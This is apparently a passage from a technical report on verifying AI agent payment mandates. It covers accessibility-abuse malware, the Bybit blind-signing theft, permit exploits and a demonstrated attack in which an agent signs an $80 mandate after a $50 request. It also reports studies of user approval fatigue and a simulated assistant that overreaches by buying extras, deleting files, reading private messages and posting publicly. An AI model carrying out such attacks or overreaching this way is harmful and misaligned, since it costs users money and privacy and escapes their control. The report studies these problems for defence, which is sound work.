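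That is useful against modified phones and fake wallet apps, but much banking malware modifies neither the operating system nor the wallet. It uses Android's accessibility permission, which lets an app read the screen aloud or press buttons for people with disabilities. *Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (2026) explains that attackers have to persuade the user to switch this permission on. Once it is on, the malware can operate the real wallet app on an unmodified operating system, and an attestation can accurately report that both are genuine.

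Banking apps can themselves search for suspicious accessibility services. The same study tested how well the apps withstand an attack modeled on FjordPhantom, malware that runs a banking app inside a virtual environment and disables that search. An app's report that it found no suspicious services is therefore weak evidence on a phone that somebody else may control.

Attestations are also often missing for harmless reasons. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines, says that consumer products have limited support for them. It advises public services not to turn people away for lacking one, because those people would probably use weaker methods instead, such as codes sent by text message.

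### Synced keys, bound keys and account recovery

Some passkeys stay on one device, while others sync through a cloud account, so Dana can still sign in on a new phone if she loses hers. AP2 mentions passkeys only as a possible future way to establish trust in mandates, but any wallet maker has to choose whether its signing keys stay on one device or sync across several.

A synced key has to leave the device, if only in encrypted form, which partly undoes the protection secure hardware gives against copying. NIST accepts synced keys at the middle of its three assurance levels but not at the highest. It describes cloud account recovery as a potential weakness, because someone who gets through the recovery process may obtain the keys. Some services also let people share passkeys deliberately, as a safer alternative to sharing passwords. NIST advises public agencies to assume that any synced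 key may have more than one user.

When a website checks a passkey, one flag in the response shows whether the key can synchronize, and another shows whether it has. AP2's mandates don't define fields for either.

Keys bound to one device avoid the problem of copies in the cloud. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* does this for payments by agents by tying each passkey credential to one combination of device and card. But if Dana loses her phone, she loses the key too, so the bank has to let her enroll a new one. A criminal who persuades the bank to enroll his own key in Dana's name doesn't need to copy her old one, and his key can be stored in secure hardware and have a valid attestation.

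For this reason NIST sets rules for enrollment and recovery:

- To add a new key, the customer must sign in at the strongest level the account supports, or at the level at which they will use the new key, if that is lower.
- The service must then notify the customer through a mechanism independent of the enrollment.
- Every account recovery must also trigger a notice, with instructions for a customer who didn't request it.

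NIST still warns that attackers may trick customers into entering or handing over the code that links a new device. The rules make a silent takeover harder, but they don't help much if Dana is following the attacker's instructions and expects the notice.

Bound keys are better evidence that a signature came from a particular device, but whether they are better evidence that it came from Dana depends on how carefully her bank replaces them.

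### When the provider holds the key

If Dana's agent provider signs for her, her phone's secure chip doesn't protect the key that makes the signature. The provider should keep that key in secure hardware in a data center, but that hardware has the same limit as the chip in a phone, because it signs what the provider's servers send it.

Aviv and colleagues include the operator among their possible attackers. A malicious operator could release software with a hidden weakness, extract keys or weaken the checks. A break-in at an honest operator could have the same results. A provider can afford professional security that Dana can't, so misuse may well be rarer per mandate than on ordinary phones. But the same key may be used for every customer's mandates, so one misuse could affect all of them, whereas an infected phone affects one household.

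The receiving agent may be able to notice this failure before anyone else. If it asks for a mandate and immediately gets a signed one back, without Dana seeing an approval page, it has probably bypassed the trusted surface, which AP2 forbids. It should report the fault and not use the mandate. It should do the same with any mandate it finds in storage that has no matching approval in the provider's records.

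### Figures on malware and account takeover

Security companies have good data on malware and much poorer data on completed thefts. Kaspersky's *The number of Trojan banker attacks on smartphones increased by 56%* (2026) covers banking trojans, which are malicious programs that steal credentials for online banking and payment services. Attacks on Android phones rose by 56% in 2025, but an attack does not necessarily lead to a completed payment. The number of new installation packages rose by 271% to 255,090. Each package is a distinct file, so this figure mostly measures how many variants criminals produce.

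Zimperium's *2026 Mobile Banking Heist Report* (2026) shows what the malware can do. The company analyzed 34 active malware families that target 1,243 financial brands in 90 countries. It found that 29 of the 34 can take over accounts and transactions, and 25 can control the whole phone. Some make payments while the screen appears frozen or off, and to the bank this looks like an ordinary session by its customer.

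Zimperium, which sells protection for mobile apps, counted malware capabilities rather than victims, so a family that has robbed ten people counts as much as one that has robbed ten thousand. Its report also repeats Kaspersky's growth figures, so the two aren't independent evidence of growth. The report's 67% rise in "Android malware transactions" probably refers to malware activity rather than fraudulent payments. ThaiCERT's *Fantasy Hub* attributes a rise of the same size to the security company Zscaler and describes it as growth in malware activity between June 2024 and May 2025.

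Malware targets wallets as well as banking apps. ThreatFabric's *New TrickMo Variant* (2026) describes malware that takes over the device and is aimed at banking, fintech, wallet and authentication apps. In October 2025 the same firm reported on Herodotus, malware that mimics human behavior to evade detection, which makes it harder to recognize by the way it taps.

The FBI said in November 2025 that its complaint center had received more than 5,100 complaints of account takeover since January, with losses above $262 million. The criminals often posed as bank staff and talked customers into giving up their passwords and one-time codes. The average loss was about $51,000 per complaint, though people are more likely to report large losses than small ones.

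These figures show that criminals now commonly have the ability to sign from a victim's own phone, and that much account takeover starts with a conversation. They don't measure the share of signed mandates that come from someone other than the user. They also support treating Android and iPhone differently. Kaspersky's figures are for Android, and the trojans in the other reports mostly run there too. Apple doesn't let ordinary iPhone apps operate other apps in this way, but a scammer can still call the owner of either kind of phone.

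### The copied key and the infected phone

Suppose Dana's wallet app used to keep its signing key in an ordinary file, and an update replaces it with a new key in the phone's secure chip.

Before the update, an intruder who gets into the cloud account that stores her phone's backups can find the key there and sign mandates from another country for as long as banks and shops accept the key. After the update, the backups contain no usable key. Barring a flaw in the chip or a laboratory attack, he can no longer get the key this way.

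Suppose instead that Dana installs an app that looks like a parcel tracker and grants it the accessibility permission. At night, with the screen dark, the app opens her wallet, enters a mandate for $900 of gift cards and presses the approval button. The wallet signs with the key from the file before the update and has the chip sign after it, and the shop receives a valid signature in both cases.

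The update helped a little. The malware can now sign only while it has access to the phone, whereas a copied key would keep working after Dana erased the phone and set it up again. Requiring a fingerprint would help more, since nobody is touching the phone at that hour. The malware would have to wait for Dana to use the fingerprint sensor or obtain a passcode that the wallet accepts instead.

So when a receiving agent learns that a key sits in secure hardware, it should consider a copied key much less likely, but malware on the device almost as likely as before. A familiar device and network should change its estimates in the same way. A copied key tends to sign from an unfamiliar device and network, whereas malware on Dana's phone signs from her own device, on her home network, with the key she has used for years.

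### Signs a receiving agent can see

AP2 passes on little of this. The sample card credential on AP2's agent authorization page contains the user's public key, an issue date in May 2023 and an expiry date in September 2029. An agent can compare that key with the one that verified Dana's earlier mandates. For anything else, the agent depends on her bank or provider. NIST requires services that follow its guidelines to record when a customer added a key, but doesn't require them to share that record with agents.

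In the provider model, Dana has no key of her own. The agent can tell which model applies by where the public key comes from. UCP places a provider's key in the provider's published profile and binds a user's key to the payment credential. With a provider's key, the useful questions are about Dana's account, such as whether she signed in from a new device shortly before approving.

Where the information exists, it should move the agent's confidence that Dana used the key as follows:

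- A newly enrolled key lowers it somewhat. W3C doesn't let websites count the first fingerprint or PIN check with a new passkey as a factor in its own right, because they don't yet have any reason to trust it. A recent issue date alone is a weaker sign, because banks also renew credentials. If the key has signed several earlier purchases that Dana received and kept, confidence should rise.
- A recent account recovery lowers it sharply. Recovery exists for people who can't produce their usual proof, and an impostor is one of them. An honest recovery often means that Dana lost her phone, and NIST says that one must generally assume a lost authenticator is in the wrong hands. A mandate signed with the old key after the loss is therefore even more suspect than one signed with the new key.
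- A missing attestation hardly matters if Dana's device never supplied one. If it always did and suddenly stops, confidence should fall noticeably, because someone may have modified the phone or moved the signing elsewhere. An attestation that is present raises confidence that the key is not a copy and does little more.
- A changed device lowers it slightly. People buy new phones, and under a scheme like Visa's every new phone brings a new credential. A new phone, an account recovery and an unusually large mandate on the same day are another matter, because an account takeover would produce just that combination. With a synced key, the device can change without any change in the public key, so the agent may not notice.
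- A notice that went unanswered raises it slightly, provided the notice went to an address that Dana had long before the new key. If the address changed during the same recovery, her silence means nothing, because the notice may have gone to the thief.

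## Checking that the signed terms match what the user saw and asked for

Even when Dana approves a mandate herself on her own phone, the bytes the phone signs may not match what she reads on the screen. Security engineers call the requirement that they match "what you see is what you sign" and have been trying to meet it since the 1990s.

This requirement is hard to meet because bytes have no appearance until software displays them. The software has to turn the number 5000 and the letters USD into "$50.00", and it has to leave some fields out, because few people would read a screen full of product codes and hashes. The same signed file can also look different on two computers. A word-processing document, for example, can contain a date that updates itself. It can also hide text by making it white on a white page. If someone tampers with the software that draws the screen, Dana has nothing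 to compare the display with.

In AP2, the trusted surface is responsible for displaying the terms. Aviv and colleagues treat faithful display as a requirement that a deployment can fail to meet, and they describe several ways this can happen. The summary on the screen can differ from the signed fields. Someone can change the cart after the user reviews it but before the device signs. AP2's mandate format also lets an agent reveal some fields and withhold others, so an attacker might show the surface one value and show a checker a different one.

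A faithful screen still leaves other gaps between Dana's wishes and what her phone signs. The possible mismatches are:

- **The screen shows something other than what the device signs.** Dana reads "one camera, at most $50", and her phone signs a mandate for gift cards.
- **The signed terms are broader than the request.** Dana asked for a limit of $50, and the draft on her screen has a limit of $80.
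- **The signed object permits more than its displayed fields suggest.** The shop, the amount and the date on the screen are all correct, but the system that executes the payment lets someone take the money later or send it elsewhere.

### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves emptied a wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit with a transaction that Bybit's authorized signers had approved. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than 400,000 ether and staked ether, worth over $1.5 billion.

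The ether was in a cold wallet, meaning that its signing keys stay offline. The wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and it released funds only when at least three people had signed. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website, Safe{Wallet}, and signed them on hardware wallets, small devices that hold a signing key. That day they were making a scheduled transfer to one of Bybit's everyday wallets. In its first public post, quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), Bybit blamed an attack that "masked the signing interface" by showing the correct address while changing the underlying logic.

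Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he gave his account in a livestream about two hours after the theft. He had checked that the web address was Safe's, and the page showed the right destination and data. The data changed on its way to his hardware wallet, and Zhou said he hadn't verified the transaction on the wallet's screen before signing.

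Early explanations of the Bybit theft differed. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published four days after the theft, described the signers' own computers as a likely weak point. The security firm Sygnia then traced the attack to a Safe developer's machine, as The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reported. According to DL News, Sygnia's report did not establish when that break-in happened, and a second firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusions as Sygnia. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), Safe also said that the attackers took over a developer's laptop, and added that they hijacked login sessions for Safe's cloud service to get around its multi-factor authentication.

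*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) gives the most detailed reconstruction. The altered page worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. For them, it replaced the transaction just before the hardware wallet signed, then put the original back on the record next to the new signature. Rivas and colleagues infer that the later signers also saw the intended transfer on the website. Requiring several signers gave Bybit far less protection than it seemed to, because they all relied on the same page.

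The hardware wallets had separate screens, but these were hard to use. Blind signing means approving data that the device can't show in a form its owner can understand. When Rivas and colleagues displayed the two transactions side by side in wallet software, both were mostly unreadable numbers. The most important difference was in the operation type field, which was 1 instead of the usual 0. The value 1 made Bybit's wallet contract run another program's code as if it were its own, and that code gave the thieves control of the wallet. An expert who knew what to look for could have noticed the 1 and refused to sign. But Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with the same value a month earlier, so even the 1 might not have seemed suspicious.

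In Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*, the security researcher Taylor Monahan called the attack predictable, given the industry's long habit of blind signing. In August 2026, Bybit (2026) reported that it had recovered about $48.4 million, roughly 3% of the loss.

AP2's ban on language models in the trusted surface would not have helped, since Safe's page was ordinary web software. An agent receiving the transaction would have found valid signatures from the right people, but it could still have noticed that the transaction was unusual, because Bybit's cold wallet normally sent plain ether to a known address. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a service comparing each transaction with preset rules might have prevented the theft. Such a service reads the signed data directly, so a false screen can't mislead it.

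### A $50 request and an $80 mandate

Aviv and colleagues published their analysis of AP2 version 0.2 in August 2026. They divided a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to storing receipts, and described five ways companies might arrange their agents and tools. They searched these systematically for who could attack what and identified 48 threats.

To rank the threats, they gave each one a score for every arrangement in which it applies:

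score = 0.97 × (severity + agent factors) / 2

Severity, from 0 to 10, reflects how easily an attacker can carry out the attack and how much damage it does. The agent factors, which cover features such as autonomy, memory and tool use, also add up to a number from 0 to 10. The 0.97 is a small discount because the attacks are demonstrations, not incidents. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and eight of the 48 threats score High in at least one arrangement.

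One person assigned the original scores. Eight outside raters later applied the same rules to a sample of 25 threats and chose the same band in 111 of 120 ratings. So the method is repeatable, but the ranking depends on the formula, which gives higher scores to attacks that involve a language model. For example, reusing an old mandate has a severity of 8.9 but scores only 6.3 in the simplest arrangement because it has few agent factors. A screen that misrepresents the signed terms, as at Bybit, isn't among the eight threats. The scores are calculated as if no defenses were installed, and they don't account for how often an attack happens.

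No complete public AP2 system existed to test, so the team built its own and demonstrated five attacks, one of which involves a camera. Together, the attacks cover all eight threats rated High.

The user asks for one camera at no more than $50. The open payment mandate that the user signs allows any amount from 5000 to 8000 US cents ($50 to $80) and doesn't restrict who may receive the payment. Later the merchant presents a checkout for the same camera at $80, the agent signs the closed mandates, and the checks pass because $80 is within the signed range.

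The minimum is also odd because, taken literally, it would reject a $47 camera that the user would have been happy with. Only a price of exactly $50 satisfies both the request and the mandate.

In this test the screen didn't hide the signed terms. It described the task as buying a camera for an expected $50, and presented the $80 ceiling and the open choice of payee as headroom for the checkout. The user saw this and approved. One could argue that she therefore authorized $80, and a court might agree. But her request was for $50, and nobody asked her whether she wanted to change it. (Whether she understood what "headroom" meant is a separate question.)

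Checking whether $80 is more than $50 would have caught the problem. The system had a rule for this but left the decision to a language model. Aviv and colleagues would put the rule in fixed code instead. The trusted surface would then reject any maximum above the user's limit and any missing payee restriction, unless the user has explicitly authorized the difference.

None of AP2's own checks compares the signed terms with the user's request. They all start from the signed mandate, so they can't detect a limit that was left out of it. The comparison also requires a reliable record of the request. If Dana typed "a small camera, fifty dollars tops" into a chat, fixed code may not be able to interpret it. The surface could avoid this problem by asking her to enter the maximum price herself.

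### What a signed payment lets its holder do

If Dana pays by card, the issuer can enforce limits on the payment. If she pays with a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, her wallet signs a payment object for a smart contract. The contract runs its own code without reference to her mandate, and that code may give the signed fields a different effect from the one she expects.

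*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, November 2026) studies this gap. One of its main examples is the permit, a signed message that lets a named party withdraw tokens from the signer's account. Suppose Dana signs a permit that names Harbor Photo, 50 units of the stablecoin USDC, and Sunday as the deadline. Every field matches her mandate. But the deadline limits only when someone can submit the permit. Submitting it creates an allowance to withdraw the money, and this allowance doesn't expire. Whoever controls Harbor Photo's key can use the allowance months later to send the money to any address.

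To define the problem exactly, You and colleagues write a mandate as

M = (c, a, Y, κ, [t₀, t₁])

where c is the blockchain, a the token, Y the set of allowed payees, κ the most that may leave the account in total, and t₀ to t₁ the period in which payments may happen. A series of transfers obeys M if every transfer is on c, in a, to someone in Y and within the period, and all the amounts together are no more than κ. Call the set of all such series ⟦M⟧.

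Now take a signed object σ. Its authority closure, Auth(σ), is the set of all series of transfers that anyone holding σ could bring about, honestly or not. The object respects the mandate if

Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧

which means that nothing its holder can do breaks the user's limits. Dana's permit fails this test. Its closure includes the payment she wants, but also a transfer of 50 USDC to a stranger next month.

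The team ran such a case on a local copy of a blockchain. The permit was for 285.09 USDC, named the correct payee, and had a deadline before the end of the mandate. An attacking program submitted the permit at once and withdrew the full amount to its own address 30 days after the mandate ended.

A larger test used 2,130 computer-generated payment objects of 13 kinds and 62,979 attacking programs. For 1,680 of the objects, at least one program made a transfer that the mandate forbade. Two common checks both accepted 265 of these objects. One compares the displayed fields and the expiry with the mandate, and the other allows only approved addresses and compares the amount, token and chain.

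These 265 cases vary a lot in seriousness. Ninety are permits and similar objects that let someone redirect the money, use it too late, or both. Another 90 can start before the mandate does, 55 allow several payments that together exceed the cap by a few of the token's smallest units, and 30 are pairs of signatures that authorize the same payment twice. Because the team chose the faults and generated a fixed number of each, the figures don't show how common any of them is in real wallets.

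Simulation, in which a wallet tries out the payment before signing, did worse, accepting 840 of the 1,680. It shows only one possibility in the closure, the one where everybody behaves as intended. A permit moves no money when someone first submits it, so simulating that step makes it look harmless.

You et al. prove that, among the kinds of payment object they studied, only those that fix who gets paid, cap the total and expire in time can comply with a mandate like Dana's. Ordinary permits can't comply, whatever values they contain. This result assumes that the payee may turn dishonest or lose its key. If Dana trusts Harbor Photo to choose the recipient, a few kinds of object become acceptable, but ordinary permits still fail because their allowances never expire.

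AP2's own sample code for stablecoin payments uses a transfer authorization, which names the recipient, the amount and the period, instead of a permit. This is much better, but the sample copies the recipient and amount from the payment requirements, which the seller supplies in x402, the stablecoin payment protocol the sample relies on. In tests by You and colleagues, x402's verification accepted 690 of the 780 faulty objects it applied to when a dishonest merchant wrote the requirements, and 120 when the requirements came from the mandate.

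### The companion paper

*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same team that month, compared 12 ways of authorizing a single stablecoin payment. The team tried up to nine kinds of violation on each, such as paying the wrong party, paying late or counting one payment toward two orders. All 31,800 trials came out as the team's analysis had predicted.

Those trials used local copies of code from live contracts, including USDC's, whereas the 2,130 objects in the first paper ran on a substitute token. For permits, redirecting the money and withdrawing it after the deadline both succeeded for all 300 mandates tested. This strengthens the finding about permits but doesn't independently confirm it.

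Unlike the first paper, *Signed but Unbound* also looks at real payments. It samples 26,653 USDC authorizations used between May and November 2026 on Base, a blockchain network run by Coinbase. In 98.7% of cases, anyone who held the signature could have submitted the payment.

The risk is limited because these authorizations fix the payee and the amount, so somebody who intercepts one can't take the money. They can still submit it before the intended service does, delay it, or try to pass off one payment as settling two orders at the same price. The median authorization was used about five minutes before it expired, and the median payment was about half a cent. Only 0.6% of authorizations had more than 30 days left. The paper measured the opportunity for misuse and didn't observe any misuse.

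For a receiving agent, the permit is therefore the more worrying case, because it can cost Dana the whole amount.

### How far the remedies go

Aviv and colleagues want the trusted surface to show the exact maximum instead of a vague range, and to sign only the bytes it has displayed. In the camera case, "This seller may charge you up to $80" would have been much clearer than a note about headroom. But this works only if the surface shows what is being signed. Bybit's signers saw an accurate description of a different transaction from the one they were signing.

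A second screen helps with that problem if an attacker can't control both screens. Rivas and colleagues point out that a hardware wallet with a readable display can protect its owner even when the laptop is fully compromised. But the owner has to read the display. If the head of a large exchange skipped that step, Dana may well skip it when buying a $47 camera.

People tend to check what is on a screen, so they may not notice a missing restriction. When a mandate names no payee, the surface should therefore display "any shop can charge this". This notice is easy to add and would have helped in the camera case. It works only for limits the designer thought of, which may include the shop but probably not whether the camera is new.

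**Readable signing standards.** EIP-712, a standard for signing structured messages on Ethereum, lets wallets show labeled fields instead of raw bytes. Bybit's signers still couldn't read the whole transaction, because one field contained further instructions that the wallet couldn't decode. A newer draft standard, ERC-7730, describes the fields of individual contracts so that wallets can display them more clearly. Rivas and colleagues add that Bybit could have used a contract with only the few functions it needed, which would have been easier to display.

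Even clear labels don't show what a permit allows. You et al. suggest that wallets describe the effect: "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever". Few people buying a bag of coffee would sign a permit if they saw that description.

You and colleagues also built Closure, a program of about 230 lines that works out the limits a payment object sets and compares them with the mandate before the wallet signs. It rejected all 1,680 faulty objects and accepted the other 450. The median decision took at most 12 microseconds for each kind of object. They also ran Closure in a working x402 client, where a 25 USDC purchase went through. Closure refused a 26 USDC request from the same shop, even though the client's own limit was 40 USDC.

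The perfect score deserves some caution because the same people wrote the checker and the attacks. They also used a tool that generates its own sequences of attacks. The tool broke 49 of the 56 faulty objects it tried and none that Closure had accepted. In practice, supplying Closure with correct information may be the harder part. It needs a trusted list that links Harbor Photo to its blockchain address, and another of contracts whose code is known. It rejects anything involving unknown code, so an outdated list blocks good payments but doesn't let bad ones through.

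Of these remedies, a wallet-side check is the best protection against a false screen because it doesn't rely on the screen. However, it doesn't protect against a mandate that is already too broad. For example, if Dana has signed for $80, Closure will accept $80.

A remedy that enforces the signed terms can also make it harder for users to see what they are approving. The companion paper proposes Mandatelock, a small contract that receives the payment, checks it against the signed terms and forwards it to the merchant. Mandatelock rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in testing. But in a trial with the MetaMask wallet, the approval screen showed the contract's address instead of the merchant's and didn't show the order at all. A wallet could fix this by reading the mandate and displaying the merchant's name, but that means changing the wallet as well as the contract.

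### Signs that the terms match

A receiving agent can't see what was on Dana's screen, but it may have her original message. It should check the item, quantity, price, shop and deadline in the signed mandate against that message, one at a time. The agent can match a phrase like "fifty dollars tops" to a price limit, which the fixed code that checks signatures can't do.

It should use Dana's own words for this, not a summary that it or another agent wrote later, because the summary may contain the same mistake as the mandate. It should also leave out anything the seller supplied. Aviv and colleagues write that a merchant's text may report a price or a fee but can't justify a higher ceiling.

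| What the agent finds | Effect on its confidence that the terms match |
|---|---|
| Every limit in Dana's message is in the mandate, with the same value | Raises it clearly. A false screen remains possible, but an attacker who swaps the terms would rarely choose the ones she asked for. |
| The price ceiling is higher than the one she gave | Lowers it sharply, unless a later message from her explains the change. |
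| She named a shop, but the mandate allows any payee | Lowers it sharply. If she never named one, it lowers it only slightly. |
| The only reason for extra room comes from the seller | Lowers it further, since the seller benefits from the extra room. |
| The agent has no record of the request | Leaves it roughly where it was. Similar past purchases help a little. |
| Dana approved the terms on a second device with a readable display | Raises it considerably. If the device showed only raw data, it hardly changes. |
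| Several people approved through the same website or app | Raises it very little, because one false page can mislead all of them. |
| The payment object is a permit or an open-ended allowance | Lowers it sharply for the payee and the date, even if both look right. |
| The payment object fixes the payee, total and period, and all three fit the mandate | Raises it clearly for the payment, but doesn't show that the mandate fits the request. |
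| An unsigned note with the mandate says that extra checks took place | Leaves it unchanged. In AP2's reference code, the shopping agent can write such notes itself. |

A purchase can match what the user asked for even if the mandate is too broad. If Dana set a $50 limit in her message but her mandate allows up to $80, a $47 camera from Harbor Photo fits both. The agent has good evidence that she asked for this purchase, but it should find out why the mandate's limit is $30 higher before relying on the mandate for anything else.

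## Judging whether the user understood the terms

In Aviv and colleagues' camera test, the user approved an $80 ceiling. The screen showed the amount correctly but described it as "headroom", which could easily suggest tax or shipping. The mandate let the seller charge $80 for the camera itself. So a user who signs in person, with the correct amount on the screen, may still not know what she is permitting.

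She doesn't need to understand hashes or elliptic curves. To understand her mandate, Dana should be able to answer three questions correctly without looking back at the screen:

1. What can the agent do without asking me again? It can buy one of three named cameras from Harbor Photo.
2. What is the worst it can do within the limits? It can spend the full $50 on the model I like least, possibly a refurbished one, on the last of the seven days.
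3. How do I stop it, and how long do I have? I can cancel in my provider's app until the agent pays.

The worst case matters most because Dana already knows the result she hopes for. If she can name the worst result and still approves the mandate, she has agreed to everything it allows.

*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) discusses a stricter standard, under which whoever asks for consent must be able to show that the person meant to consent and understood the important terms. Few systems meet it. EU data protection law requires companies to prove that people consented, but Ma and colleagues point out that this requirement covers the act of consenting, not whether anyone understood.

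Dana can fail to understand the terms in different ways. She may not read the screen. She may read every word but misunderstand the terms, for example by mistaking the buying deadline for a delivery date. Or she may approve because she has approved forty similar screens without a problem. Shorter text helps someone who doesn't read, plainer text helps someone who misreads, and fewer prompts help someone who has stopped paying attention.

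### Unread terms

Most research on unread terms concerns online contracts and privacy policies, which are far longer than a mandate. People who skip privacy policies are being sensible, given how long they would take to read. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) estimates that the average policy in 2021 took 17 minutes to read, and that reading the policy of every website a person visits would take more than 400 hours a year.

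People read a larger share of a short text than of a long one. *Bolder is Better* (2021) describes an experiment with a made-up social network in which only 26% of participants read the privacy policy. The average reading time was 74 seconds for 7,977 words, or about 4% of the time needed at 280 words a minute. In another experiment, people spent about a minute on a 451-word policy, or roughly 60% of the time needed. A mandate like Dana's fits on one phone screen, so she is much more likely to read it than to read a long contract.

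Reading time is only a rough guide to understanding. Ma and colleagues measured understanding directly. They asked 293 parents of young children to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs and had to scroll to the end before continuing. The parents then took a six-question quiz on the main terms, without being able to look back at the policy, and decided whether to consent. Ma and colleagues counted five correct answers as understanding.

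The median parent given a plain-text policy spent 10 seconds on it. Eight of 46 (17.4%) passed the quiz, yet 81.5% of this group said they understood the terms.

Three of the designs let parents consent whatever their quiz score. In those, 107 of the 110 parents who failed the quiz consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. Consent is evidence of understanding only if people who understand consent more often than people who don't. Here both groups consented about 97% of the time, so a receiving agent could not have used a parent's consent to judge whether they understood.

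Design changes did not consistently help. The design with an illustrated recap after the policy had the highest pass rate, 41.7%. But the design with highlighting, simple explanations, short sections and enforced pauses had a pass rate of only 14.5%, lower than plain text. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between these two designs was reliable.

The parents had little at stake, since no child was going to use the app. The quiz also tested memory, so a parent who failed may have judged a clause acceptable and then forgotten it. With real money at stake and a shorter text, more people would probably pass. It is less clear that those who still failed would withhold approval, and an agent can learn something from an approval only if they would.

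### Terms read and misunderstood

The signing request in a cryptocurrency wallet is a closer match for a mandate, because it has a short list of fields and a button. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 wallet users, three-quarters of whom had more than a year's experience. When they sign, 78% check the amount and 71% check the recipient's address. Few check the expiry time, even though respondents rated it among the easier parts to understand. 64% mainly trust a familiar wallet screen or brand, while 32% rely on data about the contract.

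A user who reads the expiry correctly can still misunderstand it. The allowance from an ordinary permit outlasts the deadline, so a user who sees "Sunday" would be wrong to conclude that her money is safe on Monday.

Qin and Duan then showed 30 people eight simulated requests. Thirteen would have signed a request for a limited amount and 12 a request for unlimited spending, although the group rated the unlimited request riskier, at 4.33 on a five-point scale compared with 2.93. Twelve would also have signed a phishing request. The group rated its risk at 3.10, slightly below the 3.27 for a genuine login to the marketplace OpenSea, so they evidently couldn't tell the two apart. The group was small, and real users might refuse more often because they could lose money.

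In a larger test with 128 wallet users, half saw the same kind of requests with a plain-language summary and a color-coded warning. They identified risky requests more accurately than the other half and reported less mental effort. Explanations worked better here than in the privacy study, perhaps because the usual wallet screen is so hard to read that almost any change would improve it.

A wrong belief about a request can be enough to get it approved. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked about 200 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with other software. Some requests included data that the task didn't need, and every request carried a warning to be careful. Participants shared the unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, compared with about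 38% when they recognized that it wasn't. Similarly, a user who believes that "headroom" means shipping may approve an $80 ceiling that she would otherwise have refused.

### Approval as a habit

Coding agents provide the best data on habitual approval because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. The figure was 93% in Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which other authors still cite.

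An approval rate of 97% doesn't show that people have stopped reading, since most of the commands are harmless. In a more informative second test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

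The testers' own files weren't at risk. The low figure also suited Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check. But the low stakes can't easily explain the decline, because they were equally low throughout.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. A plan describes in ordinary words what will happen next, and people apparently read it. If Dana approves a mandate once a month, it has more in common with a plan than with the fiftieth command of the afternoon. (A plan also contains more to disagree with, so the two rejection rates don't measure attention alone.)

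Users admit to approving prompts without reading them carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested ConLeash, a program that lets people approve an agent's actions within a chosen scope. Before the trial, they asked the 16 participants how they usually handle prompts. Only three said they read them carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

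In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a larger group described themselves more favourably. The study interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider an underestimate. Although 73.0% of all survey respondents said they fully understood how their agents behave, 62.6% doubted that agents were actually doing what they reported.

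Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A receiving agent should be equally careful. If Dana has approved twenty similar mandates, she may have considered the terms each time or only once.

Some prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of problems with coding agents' access to files, many involving deleted, overwritten or leaked data. The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the consequences clear (some involved both). For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code that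 file contains. These reports come mostly from people who complained, so they don't show how often approvals go wrong.

### Yan's simulated day

Most of this evidence comes from programmers and crypto users. In August 2026, Yan tested 113 people from outside the software industry on everyday tasks much closer to Dana's (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

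Each participant supervised an AI assistant through one simulated day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven belonged to the tasks the participant had given it, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond them:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
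- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was traveling

Yan compared three ways of giving permission. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight of the necessary ones through and passing the other ten, including all seven extra ones, to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began. For spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first, or was forbidden to act.

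| Design | People | Prompts per person | Prompts for extra actions that users approved | Extra actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% (96 of 238) | about 60% |
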